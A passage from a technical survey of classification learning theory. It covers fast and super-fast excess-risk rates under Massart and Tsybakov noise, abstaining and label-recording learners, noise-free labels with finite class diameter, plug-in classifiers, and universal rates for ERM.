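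The 2024 algorithm combines several classifiers into one that is usually outside the class, whereas the algorithm of Hanneke, Wang and Xu returns a member of the class. In each region, it finds the fewest training errors that any classifier in the class makes there and keeps the classifiers whose error count is within a tolerance of that minimum. It can output any classifier kept in every region. With high probability g* is kept in every region, so such a classifier exists. The excess risk of any such classifier is at most the sum of the tolerances over the regions.

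They call it perhaps surprising that a proper learner is enough, because it is not enough in the realisable case.

### Why half-spaces are not a counterexample

A distribution with Massart noise also satisfies the Tsybakov condition for every α below 1, because d(g) ≤ r(g)/h implies d(g) ≤ r(g)^α/h. The 2026 theorem therefore covers half-spaces with Massart noise. Its bound has no logarithm, although Massart and Nédélec proved that the logarithm is necessary.

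The two results are consistent because the theorem gives a slower power of n. With α = 0.9, it gives (V/n)^0.91, which is larger than (V/n)·log(n/V) once n/V passes about 5 · 10¹⁷, ignoring constants. At smaller sample sizes, the formula without a constant is up to 4 times smaller than the half-space lower bound. For α = 0.99 it is up to 37 times smaller, and the largest ratio grows like 1/(1 − α). So as α approaches 1, either the constant in the theorem or the sample size from which it holds must grow without limit.

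The required sample size and the constant in the theorem's rate both grow very quickly as α approaches 1. The proof requires n to be at least a constant times K^(2K)·(V + log(1/δ)), where K = 4(2 − α)/(1 − α). The constant in front of the rate includes the factor 2^((1+2α)/(1−α)), among others.

| α | q | Factor in the constant | K^(2K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 | 8 · 10²⁵ |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 · 10⁸ | about 10¹⁴⁵ |
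| 0.99 | 99 | 5 · 10⁸⁹ | about 10²¹⁰⁶ |

The theorem determines how the optimal excess risk depends on n, V and δ for a fixed α, but it doesn't give a usable number for any real data set.

The method can't help at α = 1. In the circle example, all 1,000 points have the same noise level, so there are no noisier regions to separate. Hanneke, Wang and Xu note that their algorithm becomes a single run of ERM on the whole space as α approaches 1.

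### What the learner has to know

ERM needs only the class and the data. The 2026 algorithm also needs V, δ, α and the constant in the noise condition, because these determine the tolerance in each region and the noise levels that separate the regions.

In practice, nobody knows α. Guessing too low is safe, since a distribution that satisfies the condition for one α also satisfies it for every smaller one, possibly with a different constant. But the guarantee then has the slower rate for the guessed α. If the true α is 1/2 and the learner uses 1/3, the exponent falls from 2/3 to 3/5. ERM's bound keeps the exponent 2/3 with an extra logarithmic factor, so it is better for very large n. Guessing too high can make the tolerances too strict, and the algorithm may then discard g* or have no classifier that survives in every region.

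Hanneke, Wang and Xu list as open questions whether any learner can reach the optimal rate without taking α as an input, and whether one algorithm can be optimal for every δ at once, as the best learners for the realisable case are.

They also leave open the optimal rate in expectation. If their algorithm is run with δ = 1/n, a failure with probability 1/n adds at most 1/n to the average, because the excess risk never exceeds 1. The expected excess risk is then of order ((V + log n)/n)^(1/(2−α)). This matches the lower bound when V is at least log n, so the question is open only for classes with a smaller VC dimension.

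### When the class is unknown too

ERM adapts to α, but the user still has to choose the class. For smooth boundaries, this means assuming a degree of smoothness, though the true degree is usually unknown. A class that is too small may not contain g*, and one that is too large leads to a slower rate.

Tsybakov solved this problem up to a logarithmic factor in the same 2004 paper. The procedure starts with a list of classes of increasing complexity exponent ρ, and a finite set of candidate classifiers for each, with every set containing the previous one. It runs ERM on each set. Then it picks the smallest set that passes a comparison with every larger set. To pass, the smaller set must contain a candidate whose training error is within a tolerance of the larger set's best training error. For a larger set with exponent ρ, the tolerance is

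(log n)² · max(n^(−1/(1+ρ)), D^((1−ρ)/2)/√n),

where D is the fraction of training examples on which the two classifiers disagree.

The tolerance shrinks with D, as does the variance of the loss difference. If the labels have little noise, the good classifiers are close to one another, so D is small and the comparison becomes strict. The procedure therefore adapts to the noise without estimating α.

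The final classifier has an expected excess risk of order

((log n)⁴/n)^(1/(2−α(1−ρ))),

where ρ belongs to the class on the list that contains g*. Suppose the boundary is a curve in the plane with four bounded derivatives, so ρ = 1/4, and α = 1/2. The rate is then n^(−0.62) up to logarithms. Someone who cautiously assumed only two derivatives would get n^(−0.57). The logarithms are expensive, however. At n = 10,000, (log n)⁴/n is 0.72, so the bound is nearly useless, and at a million examples the same ratio is still 0.036.

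### The cost of computing

All these guarantees assume that the learner can find a classifier with few training errors. This is difficult for half-spaces when labels are noisy. The number of errors changes in jumps as the hyperplane moves, so it has no useful gradient. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues note in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (2025) that if an adversary can change a fraction of the labels, learning half-spaces is computationally intractable under well-studied conjectures.

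Massart noise is milder, and researchers have studied it in detail for half-spaces with a geometric margin. Here the inputs x and the vector w* all have length 1, and g*(x) is the sign of w*·x. The geometric margin is the largest γ such that |w*·x| ≥ γ for every input. It is the distance from the boundary to the nearest input, and is different from the margin gap h, which measures how far the labels are from coin flips. With a geometric margin, 1/γ² plays the role of V, however many coordinates the inputs have.

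Two different error levels serve as benchmarks:

- The Bayes risk L(g*) is the average noise rate over all inputs.
- The noise ceiling (1 − h)/2 is the highest noise rate that the Massart condition allows at any input.

If 90% of inputs have noise-free labels and the other 10% have labels that are wrong 25% of the time, the Bayes risk is 2.5% and the noise ceiling is 25%.

With unlimited computing time, about 1/(hγ²ε) examples are enough for an error of L(g*) + ε, up to logarithms. Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025) derive this from Massart and Nédélec's theorem in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*. They also cite strong evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can get below the noise ceiling, (1 − h)/2. Their efficient algorithm reaches an error of (1 − h)/2 + ε with about 1/(γ²ε²) examples.

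The next table uses γ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and h = 0.5, and omits constants and logarithms.

| Learner | Labels | Error guarantee | Examples | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | no noise | ε | 10,000 | yes |
| Best learner with unlimited computing | Massart noise | L(g*) + ε | 20,000 | none known |
| Best efficient learner before 2024 | Massart noise | (1 − h)/2 + ε | 10¹⁰ | yes |
| Diakonikolas and Zarifis | Massart noise | (1 − h)/2 + ε | 1,000,000 | yes |

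Chandrasekaran and colleagues independently found an algorithm with the same guarantee. Solving n = 1/(γ²ε²) for ε gives ε = 1/(γ√n), so the efficient algorithms have a slow rate even though the labels satisfy the condition for a fast rate.

There is evidence that this is close to the best possible for efficient algorithms. Statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through estimates of averages, provably need a number of examples that grows like 1/ε². This holds even when every label is wrong with the same probability, so that the Bayes risk equals the noise ceiling. The dependence on γ is less certain. Diakonikolas and Zarifis give the lower bound as 1/(γε²) + 1/(γ²ε), or 110,000 examples in the table's setting. Chandrasekaran and colleagues give the first term as 1/(√γ·ε²), or about 32,000 examples.

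### How the efficient algorithm works

Chandrasekaran and colleagues' version is short enough to analyse here. Write the labels y as 1 and −1. The algorithm keeps a vector w, starting at zero, and classifies by the sign of w·x. For each new example it computes

u = (h·sign(w·x) − y) · x/(|w·x| + γ)

and replaces w by w − λu, where λ is a small step size. If w misclassifies the example, the step turns w towards the example's label by an amount proportional to 1 + h. If w is right, the step also goes towards that label, but its size is proportional to 1 − h. Dividing by |w·x| + γ gives inputs near the current boundary more weight. Without this division, a few inputs far from the boundary would dominate, and the algorithm would reduce a distorted version of the error rate.

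The margin assumption implies that the average of u·(w − w*) is at least

2 · (error of w − (1 − h)/2).

As long as the error of w exceeds the noise ceiling by ε, a step therefore moves w closer to w* on average. Since u has length at most 2/γ, setting λ = εγ²/2 makes the expected squared distance to w* fall by at least ε²γ² per step. The squared distance starts at 1, so within about 1/(γ²ε²) steps the algorithm must reach a vector whose error is less than ε above the noise ceiling. Each step uses one example. At the end, the algorithm tests the vectors on fresh data and picks the best one.

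The same calculation shows why the guarantee is stated in terms of the noise ceiling. When w is right at an input with clean labels, each correct answer still moves w with strength 1 − h, as if the labels there were as noisy as the condition allows. Clean inputs have few wrong labels to offset these steps, so they can move w in the wrong direction. Less noise therefore makes the problem harder for this kind of algorithm, although it is easier statistically.

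Chandrasekaran and colleagues partly address this with a ceiling that can fall as inputs get further from the boundary, in a form the learner knows in advance. The algorithm then reaches an error of the ceiling's average over all inputs, plus ε, but its guarantee requires about 1/(γ²ε⁴) examples, which is 10¹⁰ in the table's setting.

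## What happens when the Bayes classifier is outside the class?

The fast rates for Massart and Tsybakov noise relied on the assumption that g* belongs to the class. This is a strong assumption because g* can be any function of the features. Without it, Massart noise still limits how often a good classifier disagrees with g*, but the variance that matters for ERM depends on how often that classifier disagrees with g°.

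We can bound that disagreement by going through g*. Let A = L(g°) − L(g*) be the approximation error. If g disagrees with g° at a point, then one of them disagrees with g* there, so

d(g) ≤ P(g ≠ g*) + P(g° ≠ g*) ≤ (r(g) + 2A)/h.

When A = 0, this is the earlier bound r(g)/h, but when A > 0 the right-hand side is at least 2A/h, however small the excess risk is. For a finite class, the excess risk bound is of order √(Aλ/h) + λ/h, where λ = log(N/δ)/n. This is a slow rate for any fixed A > 0.

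In the running example with h = 0.5 and an approximation error A of 2 percentage points, the bound is 1.6% at n = 10,000 and 0.13% at n = 1,000,000. With g* in the class, it was 0.63% and 0.0063%. The fast rate holds only while A is at most about λ/h, which is 0.2 percentage points at n = 10,000.

### A slow rate without any label noise

A better proof can't remove the slow term, because some problems have a slow rate even though their labels contain no noise. Let X be uniform on [0, 1], and let the interval be divided into ten billion equal cells. A biased coin is tossed once for each cell to fix the label of every point in it. The coin gives 1 with probability either 1/2 + ε/2 or 1/2 − ε/2, so the label is 1 on a set whose measure is very close to that probability. After the tosses, the label is a fixed function of X, so every η(x) is 0 or 1 and the margin gap h is 1, its largest possible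 value.

Suppose the class contains only "always 1" and "always 0", and the Bayes classifier has zero risk but is far outside the class. The better classifier in the class has risk 1/2 − ε/2, and the other has excess risk ε relative to it. The difference between their losses has variance 1 − ε², so a Bernstein condition with α = 1 would need a constant of about 1/ε.

With 10,000 examples, the probability that all of them fall in different cells is 99.5%. The labels then look like independent coin tosses, and the features don't help predict the next label, so this is the two-coin problem again. Choosing the right constant classifier with 95% confidence takes about 2.7/ε² examples, or 27,000 for ε = 1%. The realisable bound log(N/δ)/n for two classifiers would reach 1% with 370 examples.

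An improper learner does no better, because although it can memorise the labels of the cells in its sample, those cells make up only a millionth of the interval. For larger samples, we can use more cells.

*Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) credits this kind of lower bound to Kääriäinen's *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case* (2006), which reduced learning to estimating a mean.

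The margin gap h measures how uncertain the label is given all the features, but the two constant classifiers don't use the features. Label variation that no classifier in the class can predict affects the comparison between classifiers just as noise does. Collecting more features can therefore raise h to 1 without making learning any easier for a given class.

### When the Bernstein condition still holds

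The Bernstein condition compares g with g°, so it can hold even when g* is outside the class. It requires that any classifier in the class with risk close to that of g° also be close to g°.

Threshold classifiers show how this can hold or fail. Let X be uniform on [0, 1], with label 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it, except on a patch of width w starting at 0.6, where the label is 0. No threshold reproduces these labels. The threshold at 0.5 errs only on the patch, so its risk is w. The main alternative is the threshold at the far end of the patch, 0.6 + w, which errs only between 0.5 and 0.6, so its risk is 0.1.

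| Patch width w | Excess risk of the rival | Disagreement with g° | Constant B for α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 19 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | none |

The labels are noise-free in every row. The constant depends on where the errors of g° fall, and a condition on η alone can't control that.

In a finite class with a unique best member, the Bernstein condition always holds with α = 1 and B = 1/Δ, where Δ is the gap in risk between the best and second-best classifiers. This is of little use in practice because the learner doesn't know Δ. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy (2019), in *Fast classification rates without standard margin assumptions*, say they know of no natural misspecified classification problem that satisfies the condition.

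The situation is better for squared error. As van Erven and colleagues note, convex classes keep the rate 1/n there even if the best predictor of all is outside the class. The midpoint of g and g° has a risk equal to the average of their two risks minus a quarter of E[(g − g°)²]. A convex class contains this midpoint, so its risk can't be lower than that of g°. Rearranging gives

r(g) ≥ ½ · E[(g(X) − g°(X))²],

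so a small excess risk forces g to be close to g°. Van Erven and colleagues also show that improper learning has no advantage in rate if the best predictor in the class is also the best among all weighted averages of its members.

The midpoint of two different classifiers is not a classifier, because it equals 1/2 wherever they disagree, and 1/2 is not a label. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy let the value 1/2 mean that the classifier declines to answer.

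### Abstaining for slightly less than the cost of a guess

In a model that goes back to C. K. Chow in 1970, a classifier may abstain for a fixed loss of 1/2 − p. A coin flip has an expected loss of 1/2, so with p = 0.01 abstaining is only slightly better than guessing.

Take two classifiers g₁ and g₂ that disagree on a fraction d of cases, and combine them into a rule that answers where they agree and abstains where they disagree. Its cost is the probability that both are wrong plus (1/2 − p)·d. Exactly one of them is wrong wherever they disagree, so this equals

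(L(g₁) + L(g₂))/2 − p·d.

The combined rule's risk is therefore lower than the average risk of the two classifiers by p·d. This reduction is largest when the classifiers are far apart, which is when it is hard to choose between them by ERM.

Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy turn this into an algorithm that uses two halves of the sample:

1. Run ERM on the first half to get ĝ, and keep every classifier whose training error is close to that of ĝ. The tolerance is larger for classifiers that disagree with ĝ more often.
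2. Combine ĝ with each classifier on the list as above, and choose the combined rule with the lowest cost on the second half.

To see why this gives a fast rate, write λ for V·log(n/V)/n and suppose that classifiers on the list disagree on up to a fraction d of cases. Their excess risk can then be as large as c·√(dλ) for some constant c, but combining two that are this far apart saves p·d. The net loss is at most

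c·√(dλ) − p·d ≤ c²λ/(4p),

whatever d is. Choosing among the combined rules adds an error of the same form. With probability at least 1 − δ, the cost of the final rule exceeds L(g°) by at most a constant times

(V·log(n/V) + log(1/δ))/(np).

This holds for every distribution, with no condition on the noise or on g*. The parameter p replaces h in Massart and Nédélec's bound. In the problem with ten billion cells, the two constants disagree everywhere, so the combined rule always abstains. With ε = 0.75% and p = 0.01, its risk is 0.49, compared with 0.496 for the better constant.

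A very small p improves the rate, but it doesn't improve the bound at ordinary sample sizes. If we ignore constants and the term in δ, then for V = 9 the bound falls below √(V/n) only at about 20 million examples when p = 0.01, compared with about 6,000 when p = 0.25.

If the learner has to answer every time, it can replace each abstention with a coin flip. The risk is then the average of the two classifiers' risks, and Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy show that it satisfies the usual bound for ERM, up to a logarithm. If the Bernstein condition holds, the rule also keeps ERM's faster rate, and the share of cases on which it abstains goes to zero as n grows. The learner does not need to know whether the condition holds. The algorithm is no easier to compute than ERM, since it has to run ERM first.

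### Learning the disputed labels directly

When the same disputed points keep recurring, a learner can do better than a coin flip by recording their labels. Suppose there are only two points, a with label 1 and b with label 0, and the class again consists of the two constant classifiers. One point has probability 1/2 + ε/2 and the other 1/2 − ε/2. A proper learner has to decide which point is more common, so its worst-case excess risk is at least about 0.17/√n. An improper learner that has seen both points can predict 1 at a and 0 at b, with no errors.

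Ben-David and Urner (2014), in *The sample complexity of agnostic learning under deterministic labels*, proved that for every VC dimension V there are classes on which every proper learner, including ERM, needs on the order of V/ε² examples to reach an excess risk of ε, although about V/ε are enough for an improper learner. Proper learners therefore lose the fast rate here, whereas they lost only a logarithmic factor in the setting of Hanneke and colleagues.

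Whether recording labels can work depends on the diameter K of the class, the largest number of points at which two of its classifiers disagree. In the example with a and b, K = 2. The constants on [0, 1] have infinite diameter, as do thresholds, intervals and half-spaces. K is at least V, and it is finite if the features take finitely many values. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, so K is at most 1,024.

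For a class with finite K and labels with a known margin gap h > 0, Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy run the abstaining algorithm with p = h/2 on two thirds of the sample. The resulting rule abstains on at most K points, and on each of these the final classifier predicts the label that point most often has in the last third of the sample.

The choice p = h/2 makes the costs match. The abstention cost 1/2 − p is then exactly the noise ceiling (1 − h)/2. Replacing an abstention with the right majority label therefore never raises the cost. Finding the majority labels at K points adds an error of order K/(nh), so the excess risk is at most a constant times

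(V·log(n/V) + K + log(1/δ))/(nh).

The class of all classifiers that output 1 at no more than nine points has V = 9 and K = 18. With h = 0.5, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the formula without its constant gives 1.7%, while √(V/n) is 3%.

If K is infinite, Kääriäinen's lower bound of order 1/√n applies even to noise-free labels. For a given VC class, the rate 1/n is therefore possible for every distribution of the features if and only if K is finite and h is a fixed positive number. K is infinite for most classes used on real-valued features. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy defend the requirement that K be finite by noting that almost all lower bounds in the field come from classes of finite diameter. They also show that, for noise-free labels, the fast rate can hold even when the diameter is infinite, if the learner knows the distribution of the features and any two classifiers disagree mostly on a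 few points.

### Noise-free labels and the cube root of the diameter

When labels are deterministic, seeing a point once is enough to know its label. Ben-David and Urner studied this case because the many features in modern data sets often determine the label almost completely, though not through a rule in any class one would choose. They showed that learning requires about 1/ε² examples if K is infinite, and that about K/ε are enough if K is finite.

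A simple learner achieves the second result. It returns the recorded label at every point in the sample and the answer of one fixed member of the class everywhere else. Bousquet and Zhivotovskiy prove that its expected excess risk is at most K/(n + 1). We can assume the fixed member always answers 0, since relabelling the points does not change the excess risk. Every classifier in the class then answers 1 at no more than K points.

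Suppose we draw n + 1 examples and hide each label in turn. The learner errs only if the hidden point appears once and has label 1. The classifier g° predicts 1 on at most K of these points and errs on the rest. The learner therefore makes at most K more errors than g°, and averaging over the n + 1 examples gives the bound.

This learner makes almost no use of the class, and the best known lower bound was V/ε. The class of two constant classifiers on 1,000 points has V = 1 and K = 1,000, so the upper and lower bounds differed by a factor of 1,000.

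Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues closed most of this gap in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026). For fixed V and δ, about K^(1/3)/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Their learner runs ERM, then replaces its predictions at the training points with the recorded labels.

The cube root comes from balancing two ways to succeed. Suppose two constants disagree on K points with total probability q, and we fix each point's label with its own single toss of a coin with bias γ. Choosing the wrong constant increases the risk by qγ, which we set equal to ε.

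- The learner finds the direction of the bias if it sees about 1/γ² of these points. This takes n = 1/(qγ²) = 1/(εγ) examples.
- The learner can also choose the wrong constant and still do well, if the labels it has recorded correct enough errors. It records about a share nq/K of the points, and this share has to be of order γ. This takes n = Kγ/q = Kγ²/ε examples.

The hardest bias makes the two numbers equal, which happens at γ = K^(−1/3), and both are then K^(1/3)/ε.

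For K = 1,000 and ε = 1%, this gives γ = 0.1, q = 0.1 and n = 1,000. About 100 examples fall on the disputed points, and ERM picks the wrong constant about one time in six. The wrong constant alone would give an excess risk of 1 percentage point, but the learner has also recorded about 95 of the 1,000 labels, which cuts the excess risk to about half a percentage point.

The next table compares the formulas for V = 1 and ε = 1%, without constants or logarithms.

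| Diameter K | Old lower bound, V/ε | Recording labels only, K/ε | ERM plus recorded labels, K^(1/3)/ε | ERM for any labels, V/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 220 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Once K reaches 1/ε³, recording labels no longer helps, and the number of examples is the same as for an infinite diameter.

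For two classifiers, Ben-David and colleagues prove an explicit version,

n = 8·(K^(1/3)·log(4/δ)^(2/3) + 2·log(4/δ))/ε.

With K = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 28,000 examples for ε = 1%, slightly more than a plain majority vote needs. For ε = 0.1%, it is 284,000, compared with 2.7 million for the majority vote.

The ERM choice has the fewest errors in any pair of classifiers that contains it, so we can extend the result to a finite class by applying the bound to every pair. For an infinite class, the learner uses part of the sample to pick one classifier for each labeling of those points, then runs the method on this finite list. The number of examples becomes K^(1/3)·V^(2/3)/ε, plus terms in δ and logarithms.

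For every V and every large enough K, some class needs this many, up to logarithms. The growth with K^(1/3) is unavoidable for almost every class, because the lower bound requires only two classifiers that disagree on K points and agree on one other point.

Ben-David and colleagues also refine the case of infinite diameter, where V can greatly overstate the difficulty. For example, the class of thresholds on the line, with labels changed at any 20 or fewer points, has VC dimension 41. The usual bound V/ε² then gives 410,000 examples at ε = 1%, ignoring constants. Thresholds alone have VC dimension 1, so they contribute only 1/ε² to the refined bound. The changes add about 20·log(1/ε)/ε, for a total of about 19,000 examples.

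## Can excess risk fall faster than 1/n?

It can, in two ways. If η is smooth and the density of the features never gets close to zero, the excess-risk bound for a classifier built from an estimate of η can fall faster than 1/n. If the distribution stays fixed as n grows, the excess risk of ERM over a finite class falls exponentially.

Neither result conflicts with the lower bound of order V/(nh) for Massart noise. The proof of that bound builds a new distribution for each n, with isolated points that each have a probability of about 1/(nh²). Labels at other points give no information about the label at such a point. Smoothness rules these distributions out, because a point's label can then be inferred from its neighbours. A fixed distribution can contain rare points, but their probabilities don't shrink as n grows, so each of them eventually appears many times in the sample.

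### Estimating η instead of counting errors

A plug-in classifier estimates η from the data and predicts 1 wherever the estimate η̂(x) is at least 1/2. Audibert and Tsybakov showed in 2007 that excess risk can fall faster than 1/n and that plug-in classifiers do not generally converge more slowly than ERM, contrary to two conjectures suggested by early work on fast rates.

The second conjecture came from a simple bound. The excess risk of a plug-in classifier, measured against g*, is at most twice the average error of η̂. With d features and an η of smoothness s, this error is of order n^(−s/(2s+d)), which is slower than 1/√n for every s and gets worse as d grows. ERM over classes with smooth boundaries reaches 1/√n for any d. Audibert and Tsybakov point out that this comparison isn't quite legitimate, because smoothness of η and smoothness of the boundary don't imply each other, so the two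 rates cover different sets of distributions.

They make three assumptions:

- Smoothness s: near any point x, some polynomial of degree below s matches η up to a constant times the distance from x to the power s. For s = 1, this means that η has a bounded slope.
- Tsybakov noise with margin exponent q, ignoring exact ties.
- Density: the features lie in a bounded region of d-dimensional space without sharp cusps, and their density there stays between two positive constants.

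To estimate η(x), fit a polynomial to the labels of the training examples within a distance of about b from x, and take its value at x. About n·b^d examples are that close, so the randomness of their labels causes an error of about 1/√(n·b^d). The variation of η within that distance causes an error of about b^s. The two are equal at b = n^(−1/(2s+d)), and the total error is then of order

ε = n^(−s/(2s+d)).

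The probability that η̂(x) differs from η(x) by more than t is at most a constant times e^(−c(t/ε)²) for some c > 0, so errors much larger than ε are very unlikely.

The plug-in classifier disagrees with g* at x only if η̂(x) and η(x) are on opposite sides of 1/2. If η(x) is 0.9, any estimate above 0.5 gives the right answer, so an error of 0.3 does no harm. Almost all mistakes therefore happen where η is within about ε of 1/2. Such points have a probability of order ε^q at most, and a mistake there costs at most 2ε. The excess risk is of order ε · ε^q, which is

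n^(−s(1+q)/(2s+d)).

Points where η is further from 1/2 add only a constant factor. Where η is about 2^j·ε away from 1/2, the excess risk from a mistake times the probability of such points grows like 2^(j(1+q)). But the chance of a mistake falls like e^(−c·4^j), so the sum over all j is finite.

When d = 2, s = 2 and q = 1, the exponent is 4/6, so the rate is n^(−2/3). The margin exponent q is 1 when η crosses 1/2 with a non-zero slope. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples give b = 0.22, about 460 examples close enough to each point, and ε = 4.6 percentage points. The excess risk is then about 0.2%, compared with 4.6% or more from the simple bound. Audibert and Tsybakov also prove that no classifier has a faster guaranteed rate when q·s is at most d, as it is here.

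### When the exponent passes 1

The exponent s(1+q)/(2s+d) is above 1 exactly when (q − 1)·s > d, which requires a margin exponent q above 1 and a very smooth η.

Audibert and Tsybakov's example puts X uniformly on a ball centred at zero and sets

η(x) = 1/2 − C·‖x‖², for a small constant C.

The points where η is within t of 1/2 form a smaller ball of radius √(t/C), which has probability proportional to t^(d/2), so q = d/2. Since this η is smooth to every order, we can take s = 12. With d = 6, we have q = 3 and the exponent is 12 · 4/(24 + 6) = 1.6. At n = 10,000 the rate is about 4 · 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁴ for 1/n, again ignoring constants.

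In this example η touches 1/2 at the centre and is below it everywhere else. If η instead crossed 1/2 inside the region with a bounded slope, the exponent would be below 1. It would need a distance at least proportional to t to climb from 1/2 to 1/2 + t, and by the density condition the points along the way would have probability at least a constant times t. So q would be at most 1, and the exponent at most 2s/(2s + d).

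A super-fast rate therefore means that one label is at least as probable as the other throughout any connected part of the region. Audibert and Tsybakov call the resulting set of distributions "rather poor". In the preprint of the same paper, *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers under the margin condition*, they prove that an η with bounded slope can't even touch 1/2 inside the region if q is above d. Their lower bound doesn't cover the super-fast cases, so it leaves open whether the exponent 1.6 is the best possible.

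Super-fast rates also depend on the lower limit on the density. Without it, the best possible rate is

n^(−s(1+q)/((2+q)s+d)),

which is always slower than 1/n. The exponent in the first example drops from 2/3 to 1/2, and in the second from 1.6 to 0.73. In areas of low density few examples are close to any given point, so η̂ can be wrong there even where the labels are far from coin flips.

A form of ERM reaches this slower rate. It lists candidate functions for η, turns each into a classifier, and picks the one with the fewest training errors. Audibert and Tsybakov conclude that the main difference lies in whether one assumes that η or the boundary is simple, more than in the choice between ERM and plug-in.

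Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025) extended super-fast rates to neural networks in *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers*. They assume a margin gap and fit a network to labels of 1 and −1 by squared error, with a penalty on the weights. The network's output then estimates η up to rescaling, and its sign is the prediction. If training finds the minimiser, the excess risk falls like n^(−a), where a can be arbitrarily large if η is smooth enough. Networks trained with the hinge loss, a convex substitute for counting errors, are harder to analyse in this way. The proof in *Optimal Convergence Rates of Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) doesn't give Audibert and Tsybakov's faster rate even under the density condition, because it controls the fitted network only as a whole, not at each point.

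### A margin gap and a smooth η together

Plug-in classifiers have exponential rates under Massart noise when η is smooth. If |2η(x) − 1| ≥ h everywhere and the slope of η is at most L, then η differs by at least h between any input where g* predicts 1 and any input where it predicts 0. The two sets of inputs are therefore at least h/L apart, with no inputs in between. Audibert and Tsybakov believe that such a gap is close to necessary for their result. In 2005, Koltchinskii and Beznosova had already proved an exponential rate for η with bounded slope.

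Suppose X is uniform on the two intervals [0, 1] and [1.2, 2.2], and the label is 1 with probability 25% on the left interval and 75% on the right. We estimate η(x) by the average label of the examples within 0.1 of x. This window never reaches across the gap between the intervals, and on average it contains at least 500 of 10,000 examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the estimate at any given x is on the wrong side of 1/2 with probability below 10^(−25).

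ERM over thresholds has an excess risk of order 1/n on the same distribution. The last example before the corridor has label 1 with probability 25%, and moving the threshold to its left then removes a training error. ERM therefore often places its threshold outside the corridor and mislabels a stretch containing about 1/n of the inputs. Because a threshold can sit at any point, a single misleading label near the edge can shift ERM's threshold, whereas the plug-in classifier averages that label with hundreds of others.

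### One distribution and a finite class

For a finite class and a fixed distribution, the excess risk falls exponentially in n without any assumption about η. Let Δ be the gap between L(g°) and the next lowest risk in the class. If every classifier has the same risk, there is no gap and the excess risk is always zero.

ERM has a positive excess risk only if some g with L(g) ≥ L(g°) + Δ makes no more training errors than g°. As in the example with 999 coin flips, Hoeffding's inequality for the difference between their errors limits the probability of this to e^(−nΔ²/2) for each g. By the union bound, the probability that it happens for any of the N classifiers is at most

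N · e^(−nΔ²/2).

The excess risk never exceeds 1, so its expectation has the same limit.

In the running example, the bound is 2 · 10⁻¹⁹ for a gap Δ of 10 percentage points and 0.4% for a gap of 5 points. For a gap of 1 point, it stays above 1 until n reaches about 138,000. At n = 10,000, it is smaller than the maximal inequality's bound of 1.9 points only if Δ is above about 4.7 points.

No learner can do better than an exponential rate. Hanneke and Moran prove this with a single point x at which two classifiers in the class disagree. Every example has X = x, and the label is 1 with probability either 2/3 or 1/3. Under either distribution, all n labels are 1 with probability at least 3^(−n). After such a sample, the learner's prediction at x is the less likely label under one of the two distributions, which gives an excess risk of 1/3. This happens for at least one of the distributions at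 infinitely many n, so the expected excess risk under that distribution is at least 3^(−n)/3 infinitely often.

### ERM over infinite classes

In an infinite class, the risks can come arbitrarily close to the lowest one, so there may be no gap Δ. Hanneke and Xu determined what remains true of ERM for every class with at least three classifiers, with no restriction on the labels:

- If the class is finite, the rate is e^(−n).
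- If the class is infinite and V is finite, the rate is o(1/√n), which means that √n times the excess risk goes to zero for every distribution.
- If V is infinite, the rate can be arbitrarily slow.

Koltchinskii's result already covered the middle case when the near-best classifiers all become close to one another. Hanneke and Xu also allow several different best classifiers, because they only need the distance from ĝ to the nearest one to go to zero. But no single speed of convergence holds for all distributions.

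To prove this, Hanneke and Xu use the fact that every infinite class has a sequence of labelled points such that, for every k, some classifier in the class agrees with the first k − 1 labels and disagrees with the k-th. Their distribution draws the k-th point with probability p_k and gives it a random label that is slightly more likely to match its label in the sequence.

Each point is a two-coin problem that is hardest at its own sample size. A point with probability 1% appears about 10,000 times among a million examples. At the worst bias for 10,000 tosses, the expected excess risk is 0.0017 on that point, or 0.000017 overall. This is a tenth of the worst case for two coins at n = 1,000,000, and for a point with probability p_k the factor is √p_k. These factors go to zero as k grows, because the probabilities sum to 1. But we can make a point's hardest sample size as large as we like by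 choosing a smaller bias, so √n times the excess risk can go to zero as slowly as we like.

### What other learners achieve

ERM can learn thresholds on the whole numbers more slowly than another learner does. Suppose every label is 0 and the features have no upper limit. Every threshold predicts 1 from some number onwards, but if that number is high enough, the risk is arbitrarily close to zero. ERM may choose the threshold just above the largest number in the sample, which leaves an error of about 1/n. A learner that predicts 0 everywhere until it sees a label 1 makes no errors.

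For the realisable case, Bousquet and colleagues proved that the best universal rate for any class with at least three classifiers is exponential, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. Hanneke and Moran extended the theory to all distributions in January 2026 and found four possibilities: e^(−n), e^(−o(n)), o(1/√n), and arbitrarily slow. The rate e^(−o(n)) is almost exponential. If a class has this rate, then for any function ψ(n) that grows more slowly than n, such as n/log n, some learner has the rate e^(−ψ(n)), but no learner has an exponential rate on every distribution.

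Whether an infinite class has the almost exponential rate depends on whether an opponent can continue a certain game forever. The opponent names a point, is told its label, and then names the next point. The points must be chosen so that, whatever the labels are, some classifier in the class fits all of them so far. If the opponent can always continue, the class has an infinite Littlestone tree. For thresholds on the real line, the game can go on forever because the opponent can always name the midpoint of the interval where the threshold could still lie. For thresholds on the whole numbers, the first label of 1 leaves only finitely many thresholds, so the game ends.

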